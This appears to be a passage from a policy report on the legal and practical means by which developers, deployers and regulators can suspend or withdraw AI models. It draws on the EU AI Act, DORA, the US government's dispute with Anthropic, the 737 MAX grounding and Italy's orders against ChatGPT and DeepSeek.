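Liability can make a developer more or less willing to withdraw a model. If victims can sue for the harm a model causes, the developer has more reason to withdraw it. If its contracts also prevent customers from claiming for outages, it may withdraw the model too readily, because customers bear most of the cost. In the earlier example, a developer that bears 20% of the harm but only 5% of the cost of withdrawal would withdraw the model at a 0.5% probability of harm, well below the social threshold of 2%.

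Developers may also worry that a suspension will look like an admission of fault. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence reduces that risk by generally barring plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after a harm to prove negligence or a defect. The rule doesn't bar evidence of earlier warnings that the company ignored, so an internal email urging a suspension could damage the company's defense more than the suspension would.

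### Whether companies can be trusted with the decision

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for relying on a careful developer on the grounds that the size of AI's risks depends on the people who build it. They choose the safeguards, run the tests and can hold a model back when something looks wrong. Amodei also thinks good practice spreads, because recruits and customers who favour a careful company push its rivals to copy it. According to Amodei, Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

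Some of Anthropic's internal arrangements support that argument. The company promises to protect employees who report breaches of its scaling policy, offers them an anonymous channel, and shows complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. An executive who suppressed a serious warning would therefore take a considerable risk. But the company made these commitments itself, and its board can change the policy after consulting the trust, even without the trust's consent.

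Employees are in a better position than most outsiders to judge whether such arrangements work. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models altogether. Employees who understood the implications of releasing the models feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought their leaders no longer appreciated how severe the risks were.

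An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Six days later, Anthropic announced its delay and release pause.

The anonymous sources may not be typical of their colleagues, and their fears mostly concern models the public doesn't have. The announcement of 30 November is also evidence against the simplest version of their complaint, that executives will never accept a delay. But the report shows that well-informed people inside the same company can disagree widely about the danger. The outcome then depends on who makes the final decision, and at all three companies that is normally someone in management or a body within the company.

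Outsiders disagree about the companies' motives. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI earlier in 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that it wasn't "a genuine call to slow down". Lifland's objection applies even if the companies are sincere. Lifland argues that government decisions to block models would involve contested judgements and many serious problems, but would still be better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities for the public.

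Amodei partly agrees, and in the same essay he calls for legislation that would let government block the training or deployment of models whose safety measures have not kept up with their capabilities. A chief executive can be sincere about caution and still want an outside authority, because a company loses less to its competitors by stopping if the same rule binds all of them.

### What state laws add

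Three US states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. These laws make it harder for a company to hide a danger, but none gives an official the power to shut a system down. Perez describes state AI statutes in general as requiring reporting, assessment or disclosure, and as giving no power to interrupt a running system.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

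SB 53's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks comes closest to requiring them to withdraw a model. If a company's framework promised withdrawal in certain circumstances and the company failed to do so, California could seek a penalty. But the company writes the framework, so it can leave out any such promise, and it can amend the framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in documents separate from its scaling policy.

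New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and will require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that prohibition.

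Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor might discover that a company has ignored its own safety procedures, but an annual audit is too slow to catch a model that becomes dangerous between visits. Even New York's 72-hour deadline is about as long as OpenAI took to release its GPT-4o update, recognise the problem and begin the rollback.

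The federal government has encouraged more continuous scrutiny without requiring it. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 advocated steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's decision to admit independent evaluators. Those evaluators could notice a danger well before an incident report reached a state office, but the accord is voluntary, so the company would still decide whether to switch the model off.

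## Deployers stopping use through legal duties, procurement rules and contracts

A deployer can stop using a model without waiting for the developer to act. The hospital in the earlier example can close its agent's account with the pharmacy database in an afternoon, and a bank can stop sending requests to a model it no longer trusts, though their contracts may oblige them to keep paying. Stopping doesn't prevent other hospitals and banks from using the model, and the most a deployer can do for them is raise the alarm.

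Sometimes only the deployer can stop a system. This was the case with the special versions of Claude that the US Department of Defense used until autumn 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic handed over a finished model and then could not "access, alter, or shut down" it, or see what staff asked it. The company's limits on military use were contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing.

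### The duty to suspend in the EU AI Act

For some systems, EU law will make this choice an obligation. *Article 26* of the EU AI Act applies to deployers of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI built into products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor how the system performs, following the provider's instructions for use. If the deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must without undue delay inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products), and suspend its use of the system.

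If a bank's staff noticed that its credit-scoring system had begun to reject nearly everyone over sixty, the bank would report the problem and go back to assessing applications by hand. A reasonable suspicion is enough, so staff would not have to prove discrimination or find the cause first.

The order of notification changes after a serious incident, such as a death or major damage to property. The deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This order makes sense if the provider is the one that can warn other customers or correct the fault.

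The duty in Article 26(5) doesn't explicitly require the deployer to weigh the danger against the harm from stopping. But the Act's definition of risk comes from EU product law, which covers only danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for a product's purpose. A hospital could argue that a triage tool with occasional errors is acceptable if the alternative is a longer wait for every patient. The article also sets no condition for resuming use, so the deployer has to judge when the risk has gone.

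Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can spot anomalies, override an output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that the deployer must choose an overseer with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a junior loan officer who expects a reprimand for halting a day's lending probably won't press the button.

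None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that Cooley says took effect on 27 July. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A hospital with an AI diagnostic device therefore has another twenty months before the Act can require it to suspend use, though medical-device law applies in the meantime. Many everyday uses of general-purpose models, such as drafting letters or writing code, aren't high-risk, so the duty won't apply to them.

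### US rules for federal agencies

US federal agencies already have a comparable duty under memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets benefits normally count.

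Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, trained operators and a way to appeal. If a use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. The word "safely" can be read as allowing an orderly changeover, but the memorandum sets no time limit for it.

An agency can keep using a noncompliant system if its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer must find, in writing, that meeting a requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The second ground is easier to meet the more an agency depends on the system. But the officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and normally publish a summary.

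Agencies also judge their own compliance. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had implemented all the required practices and had no active high-risk uses that failed to comply. An agency can keep a system running without an outside body confirming such claims. Limited pilots and AI used as a component of a national security system are exempt.

According to the National Law Review, a companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, requires agencies to secure the right to monitor and evaluate an AI system regularly throughout the contract. Contracts must also satisfy the minimum practices for high-impact uses. M-25-21 adds that agencies should consider terms that prevent vendor lock-in. Without such terms, an agency with a duty to stop using a system might lack evidence that it should stop, or be unable to afford to.

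In December 2025, OMB added another reason for ending a contract. Its Memorandum M-26-04 requires contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The memorandum implements an executive order under which a vendor that fails to correct a breach may have to pay for removing its model.

### What a contract needs to allow

Where no such rules apply, a deployer's ability to stop using a model depends largely on its contracts. A deployer that pays only for what it uses can stop cheaply. For example, in October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government, agreed to a 40% discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). A customer that has promised a minimum spend may have to pay for the suspended model and its replacement at the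 same time.

Customers often can't end a contract unless the supplier has breached it or they give notice. But a model can become too dangerous for one customer without the developer breaking any promise, for instance if it gives bad advice about a rare drug that only a few hospitals use. Those hospitals need a right to suspend use of the model if they reasonably suspect it is unsafe, and then to terminate the contract if the developer hasn't resolved the problem by an agreed date.

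Deployers also need notice of changes to the model, because a new version can behave differently in ways their old tests would miss. When the contract ends, they need their records back in a format another supplier can use. Some things may not transfer. For example, a bank that has trained a hosted model further on its own examples can keep the examples, but usually can't take the trained model to another supplier.

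A fallback model helps only if it doesn't share the fault. A second model from the same developer might have the same weakness, and a product sold under another brand might run on the model the deployer has just stopped using. Even an independent substitute needs testing in advance, because instructions written for one model may work poorly with another.

Developers usually reserve the right to suspend customers, as Anthropic does for breaches of its usage policy. A hospital would like thirty days' warning, but a developer that finds someone using its model to design a weapon can't wait that long. A sensible compromise would require notice for commercial disputes and allow immediate suspension for urgent dangers, limited to the offending account where possible. The hospital would still need a plan in case the whole model became unavailable.

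### Exit strategies for banks

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has regulated the contracts that banks and most other financial firms sign for outside digital services, so these firms can't leave all the terms to negotiation. DORA defines those services broadly enough to include a hosted AI model.

Suppose a bank uses such a model to screen payments for money laundering. DORA's strictest rules apply to services that support a "critical or important" function, one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. Payment screening very probably qualifies. Before signing a contract, the bank must consider how hard the provider would be to replace.

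The contract has to specify termination rights and notice periods, and guarantee that the bank can recover its data in an accessible format. It must also include a transition period during which the provider keeps the service running while the bank moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house. The bank must be able to terminate if:

- the provider significantly breaches the law or the contract;
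- monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the service's performance;
- the provider has shown weaknesses in managing digital risks;
- the arrangement prevents the financial supervisor from supervising the bank effectively.

Changes in performance are the most useful of these grounds for AI, because if a model starts missing suspicious payments, the bank can stop using it without proving that anyone breached the contract.

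DORA also requires the bank to document an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and show how the bank could leave the provider without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory obligations or harming customers. For payment screening, the bank might keep the fixed rules that the model replaced, run them on real payments every few months, and retain enough analysts to handle the extra false alarms.

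The transition period helps less when the model is the problem. A bank that leaves because the model misses money laundering gains little from six more months of the same service. A government order could also prevent the provider from continuing. DORA also requires contingency measures for interruptions, and in an emergency the bank would depend much more on its old detection rules and analysts than on the transition clause.

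Exit plans can also fail when many banks use them at once. Each bank draws up its own plan, so fifty banks could unknowingly choose the same backup provider. If they all had to switch in the same week, that provider might not have enough computing capacity to serve them.

### The US government's break with Anthropic

The US government's decision to stop using Anthropic's products is the best-documented example of a large deployer giving up a model it relied on. The decision arose from a dispute over terms of use, not a malfunction in Claude.

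Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding it to the military platform GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it publicly refused on the 26th.

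President Trump responded on 27 February by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. In a four-page memorandum giving the Pentagon's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, had sought a role in approving operational decisions, and had become increasingly hostile in the press.

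Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon more generally, arguing that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. That worry is fair for a model on the developer's own servers, which the developer can switch off, but much weaker for one that Anthropic can't access once the Pentagon has installed it. According to the District Court, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

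The timing also suggests that officials weren't responding to an immediate danger. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and the next morning Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. A federal appeals court likewise identified Anthropic's refusal as the reason for the designation, in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

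#### The legal basis

The Pentagon sent a separate letter under each of two statutes, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, allows the secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems to guard against sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 law on federal supply chain security.

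The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government more typically applies to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The administrative law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Courts have since disagreed about the designation, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the appeal as ongoing in November.

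#### How hard Claude was to replace

Civilian agencies quickly stopped using Anthropic's models. GSA suspended the models on its shared AI platform on the day of the president's order, and the government's personnel office blocked access immediately. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, an organisation would know its dependencies and alternatives before it decides to stop.

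The Pentagon took far longer to stop using Anthropic's products. On 5 March, its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove them, or until about the start of September. Officials needed more than a month to begin replacing the tools used for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that Michael estimated on 10 September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic. In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, in an article that Prensa Libre republished as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

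The process took about seven months. A court order in March blocked part of the government's action, which may have reduced the pressure to meet the deadline, so the time taken can't be attributed to technical difficulty alone.

Michael told reporters that users of Maven, a military data-analysis system built by Palantir, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said replacing Claude hadn't hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had reasons to present the change as a success, since Michael had helped bring it about and Palantir sells to the Pentagon. But Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute.

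An anonymous official told Vincent that a task that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's restrictions, which kept staff from building agents or connecting the AI to their email, so the gap doesn't show that the new models were worse.

The Pentagon had advantages that it might not have in a safety emergency. Claude still worked during the phase-out, Anthropic had offered to help with the move, and several competitors were ready to supply alternatives. If officials had discovered in February that Claude was corrupting intelligence reports, they would have had to choose between using a faulty model for months and doing without it.

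#### Effects beyond the government

The decision also affected companies outside the government. Within days, ten defence companies backed by one investment firm had started replacing Claude in their defence work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with concerns. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and disrupted work, and said their members had no clear guidance on products made with Claude's help.

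A very large customer can therefore influence other deployers more than an ordinary hospital can. This influence would be useful if the model were dangerous, but it works just as well when the customer objects to something else. The government itself was divided. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban in September after comments by the commerce secretary. GSA agreed its discount on Claude the following month.

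### Whether deployers decide well

Deployers often see failures first. A hospital pharmacist notices a wrong dose before anyone at the developer does, and knows whether it was harmless or could have killed a patient. The hospital's managers know how many staff they could call in and which operations they would have to postpone, so they can estimate the effects of stopping the system much better than the developer can.

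Deployers know much less about the cause of a fault. M-25-21 tells agencies without access to a model to test it by sending it questions and examining the answers, or by giving the vendor test data. These methods can reveal an error but may miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. If two hundred hospitals each see one strange answer, each might reasonably ignore it, and nobody will recognise the pattern unless they all report to the same place.

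Relying on an AI system can weaken a deployer's judgement as well as its ability to stop using the system. If the pharmacists who used to check orders by hand have left, the hospital has fewer people who would notice a wrong order, and suspending the system would itself endanger patients. Managers then have a strong reason to hope that any warning about the system is false.

Competition adds another problem, which the earlier figures illustrate. Suspending the model everywhere would cost $2 billion and prevent $100 billion of harm if the danger is real. If both are split equally among 100 firms, one firm's suspension costs $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm. Each firm's suspension is still worth its cost to society once the probability of danger passes 2%.

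If the firm would bear only 10% of the harm its own use causes, or $100 million, but the full $20 million cost of stopping, it waits until the probability reaches 20%. If stopping alone would also lose it $20 million of business to rivals that keep using the model, its cost doubles and it waits until 40%. Society doesn't lose the extra $20 million, because the rivals gain it, but it still delays the firm's decision. If every firm had to stop together, no rival could take the business and the threshold would fall back to 20%.

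These invented numbers don't fit some deployers well. A hospital could have a threshold close to society's if its patients would suffer most of the harm and it would have to compensate them. A public agency has few competitors and may stop too readily if the people who lose a service have little influence over the agency. The Pentagon's decision shows that a deployer's motives can also have little to do with the probability of an accident.

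Deployers have the strongest claim to legitimacy when they stop only their own use. An organisation doesn't normally need to prove that a tool is dangerous before declining to use it. The District Court ruled against the government but accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier. It objected to the wider measures, including the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Anyone who wants to stop other people from using a model needs the legal power to do so and evidence from more than one customer's experience.

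## Sectoral regulators and their limited reach over general-purpose models

Within their own industries, sectoral regulators collect reports from the firms they supervise, and the law lets them take an unsafe product out of use or stop a firm from doing something dangerous. This power is most developed in aviation, where regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft that airlines and passengers relied on every day.

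### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea thirteen minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. Investigators traced both crashes to flight-control software that pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Regulators began to act before anyone had established this cause for the second crash.

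China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March and the European regulator followed on 12 March, according to Perez. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, was the last of the main aviation regulators to ground it. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reports that the FAA had kept reaffirming that the MAX was safe while dozens of countries grounded their fleets. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, and the president announced the decision, according to Reints (2019) in *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*. Boeing recommended suspending the worldwide fleet of 371 aircraft, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. airlines, Boeing ground all 737 MAX aircraft after FAA reversal*.

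The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) is an emergency order based mainly on 49 U.S.C. § 46105(c), which lets the agency's head issue orders that take effect immediately in an air safety emergency. The FAA didn't need a judge's approval or a hearing.

The FAA didn't need proof of the cause either. That day, investigators had learned from the wreckage how the Ethiopian aircraft was configured just after take-off, and the agency had received better satellite data on the flight path. Together these showed "some similarities" to the Lion Air crash, enough to suggest a shared cause that needed investigating.

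The order applied to US airlines everywhere and to anyone flying a MAX in the United States. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights, and the FAA could permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

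The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash, but four and a half months after the first. In December 2018 its own analysts had estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer as many as fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A House committee published that analysis a year later. The FAA had warned pilots about the hazard and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It appears to have missed a chance to ground the aircraft earlier, despite having very good information. Unlike the Chinese regulator, the FAA also had its own reputation to protect, because it had certified the MAX.

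The grounding of the 737 MAX had no set end date and lasted twenty months. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) lifted it in November, but a separate directive required corrective work on each existing aircraft before it could fly again. Pilots needed new training, and parked aircraft needed maintenance. The FAA also had to approve each US airline's revised training programme, and it kept the job of certifying every new MAX built since the grounding. Airlines had other aircraft to fly during the grounding, and Boeing later compensated many of them.

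Perez notes that the return depended on removing the risk, not on finishing the accident investigations. AI law has nothing comparable. Of the forty AI-governance instruments Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies when a system may resume.

### Suspended permits and software recalls

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about twenty feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles stopped Cruise's driverless taxis by suspending the permits that let the company test and operate cars with nobody at the wheel.

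The department considered the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said the company had at first shown them video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed their account. The suspension applied only in California and still allowed Cruise to test with a safety driver, but the company halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

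A company whose permit is suspended has to satisfy the regulator before it can start again, and the regulator can refuse if it can't trust the company's evidence. An AI developer doesn't need such a permit to offer a general-purpose model in California, so the state has none to suspend.

The federal vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), oversaw a much milder measure in December 2023. Tesla recalled about two million cars because of problems with Autosteer, its lane-keeping feature. In US vehicle law, a "recall" is a duty to remedy a defect, and owners don't have to return their cars. According to Perez, Tesla met that duty with an over-the-air software update that restricted Autosteer and added warnings for inattentive drivers. No car had to come off the road, so this report classes the measure as a restriction.

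An AI developer could restrict a hosted model much as Tesla carried out its recall, through a software update. But the recall came more than two years after NHTSA opened its investigation. In April 2024 the agency opened another investigation, this time into whether the update had worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

### Why these powers rarely reach the model

Each of these measures applied to something the regulator already had authority over: a certified aircraft, a permit or a car with a responsible manufacturer. A general-purpose model is seldom regulated as a product in any one industry, and its developer usually holds no licence there. Regulators therefore have to act against the product built with the model or the firm using it.

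#### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a medical device immediately, and to tell hospitals to stop using it, if the agency finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm to health. The manufacturer can then have a hearing within ten days, after which the FDA can extend the order to a full recall.

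Whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended use. The FDA can stop a program sold for detecting tumours because it is a device, even if a general-purpose model does part of the work. The agency might be able to treat a model supplied specifically for that program as a component, but it would struggle to do so with a model sold for general use, such as writing emails and code. Congress has also excluded administrative software and some tools that support doctors' decisions, so much of what hospitals do with AI is outside the FDA's reach.

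#### Vehicles

NHTSA can order a manufacturer to remedy a safety defect, but only after investigating and giving the manufacturer a chance to respond. It cannot issue an emergency order as the FAA can. If a carmaker used a general-purpose model to interpret drivers' spoken commands and the model sometimes turned off the headlights, NHTSA could require the carmaker to fix the car, which it might do by disconnecting the model or changing suppliers. But the developer could keep selling the same model to everyone else, including companies in other countries that use it for driving instructions.

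#### Finance

Financial regulators have gone furthest towards supervising suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets the European financial authorities designate technology suppliers as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but none of the specialist AI developers.

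Under the EU regime, a lead overseer can inspect a critical supplier and fine it for withholding information, but can only recommend changes to how the supplier works. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will comply. If it doesn't deal with the risk, national supervisors can't order it to switch anything off, but as a last resort they can require banks to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. They must consider whether the suspension would itself disrupt the banks.

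In the UK, once the Treasury has designated a supplier as critical, the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can order the supplier itself to take or refrain from an action. If it breaks the rules, they can ban it from serving financial firms. Parliament created these powers mainly because it feared that a supplier's failure would disrupt banks' services. The powers are therefore better suited to a supplier whose system stops working than to one whose system works badly, and a ban on serving financial firms would not stop hospitals from using the same model.

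### One flaw in a hospital, a bank and an airline

Suppose a developer updates its model, and the new version sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarises long documents. An American hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' records gives a patient a drug that the record said not to give. A German bank that uses it to summarise background checks on new customers opens an account for someone its analysts had not cleared. An American airline that uses it to summarise maintenance reports dispatches an aircraft with a part that a mechanic had marked "not serviceable".

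| User | What its regulator could order | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | If the summariser is legally a medical device, the FDA could make its manufacturer stop distribution and tell hospitals to stop using it | The summariser, if it isn't a device, and the hospital's other uses of the model |
| Bank | Its supervisor could require it to stop using the model for customer checks | The same model in other industries |
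| Airline | The FAA could forbid it to rely on the summaries and ground aircraft until mechanics had rechecked the original reports | The model in the airline's booking and customer-service software |

Other agencies could add pressure; hospital inspectors, for instance, could threaten the hospital's Medicare funding over unsafe care. But probably none of the three regulators in the table could make the developer restore the previous version, which is the simplest remedy. Schools, law firms and welfare offices would keep receiving faulty summaries even if all three regulators acted.

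Three regulators would probably miss the pattern, just as separate hospitals can, because each would see only one error and could blame it on a tired nurse or a careless clerk. If each regulator starts with a 0.2% probability that the model has a serious flaw, and such a flaw makes an error like this five times as likely, one error raises the probability to about 1%. Someone who saw all three errors, and could treat them as independent evidence, would put it at 20%.

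With the costs and harms in the earlier example, suspension was worthwhile above 2%. If the same ratio holds in each sector, each regulator's own evidence would justify leaving the model running, even though the combined evidence of all three would justify suspending it. These numbers are invented. The problem gets worse if incident reports don't record which model and version a product was using.

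Aviation regulators exchange this kind of information across borders. On 20 March 2019, a week after the grounding, the FAA (2019) sent other countries' aviation authorities an update on the MAX. The regulators of hospitals, banks and airlines have no routine way to exchange such information about a model that all three industries depend on. The developer is the most likely to notice the pattern, if all three customers complain to it. But it has an interest in blaming the nurse, and it may not know that the text its model summarised was a maintenance report.

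### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Some regulators can act across all of these industries because they oversee a type of conduct rather than a single industry. Data protection authorities are the clearest case in Europe. Almost any AI service handles personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national authority limit or ban that handling. A chatbot can't serve Italians without processing their data, so an order banning that processing can amount to suspending the service in Italy.

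Italy's authority, Garante Privacy, used this power against ChatGPT in 2023. Its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the case to press reports of a technical fault on 20 March. Ten days later the authority's president, acting alone because the matter was urgent, ordered a temporary limit on processing the data of people in Italy. The full board ratified the order on 8 April, after OpenAI had blocked Italian users.

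OpenAI met the board by video on 5 April and asked it to lift the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set out nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete by 30 April to have the order suspended. It had to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object to that use, provide a way to correct or erase false information about them, and ask Italian users their age. OpenAI could complete the other two, a plan for stronger age checks and a publicity campaign, after the service returned.

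Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* that the service returned on 28 April. A single national authority had stopped a popular AI service within days and published clear conditions for its return. But those conditions didn't require OpenAI to retrain the model. A regulator worried that a model was giving dangerous medical advice would need to set very different conditions, and would probably need different staff to check that they were met.

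#### The court's decision on the fine

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches connected with ChatGPT's launch. Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU office in one country deals mainly with that country's authority. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its main EU office in February 2024, so the court held that Italy should have transferred the case to Ireland.

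OpenAI hadn't asked the court to annul the 2023 stop. The judgment also mentions an exception that lets any national authority take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. Under the GDPR, these measures last at most three months and apply only in that authority's country. Italy could therefore still suspend a service run from Ireland in an emergency, but it couldn't count on controlling what happened afterwards.

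*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that nobody may now be able to punish OpenAI for what it did before it had an EU office. Italy lost the case because the office now exists, and Ireland had no connection with the conduct when it happened. The paper suggests that a company under investigation in a dozen countries could escape all the pending fines by opening an EU office just before the first decision.

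#### DeepSeek

The authority moved faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. It asked the company for information on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores, and wasn't subject to the GDPR. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected that argument and ordered an immediate limit on processing Italians' data, with no end date. The reasons included DeepSeek's storage of the data in China and a lack of information about how it used the data.

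The order against DeepSeek had much less effect than the one against OpenAI. People who already had the app could still use it, and the website still worked, according to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. DeepSeek had no office in the EU and no European business to protect, so it had little reason to cooperate.

Italy's competition and consumer authority, AGCM, was meanwhile negotiating with DeepSeek over the same service. In December 2025 it accepted the company's promises to warn Italian users, in Italian, that the chatbot's answers might be wrong (AGCM, 2025). The communications regulator claimed the case was its responsibility because DeepSeek worked like a search engine, and AGCM took several pages to explain why it disagreed.

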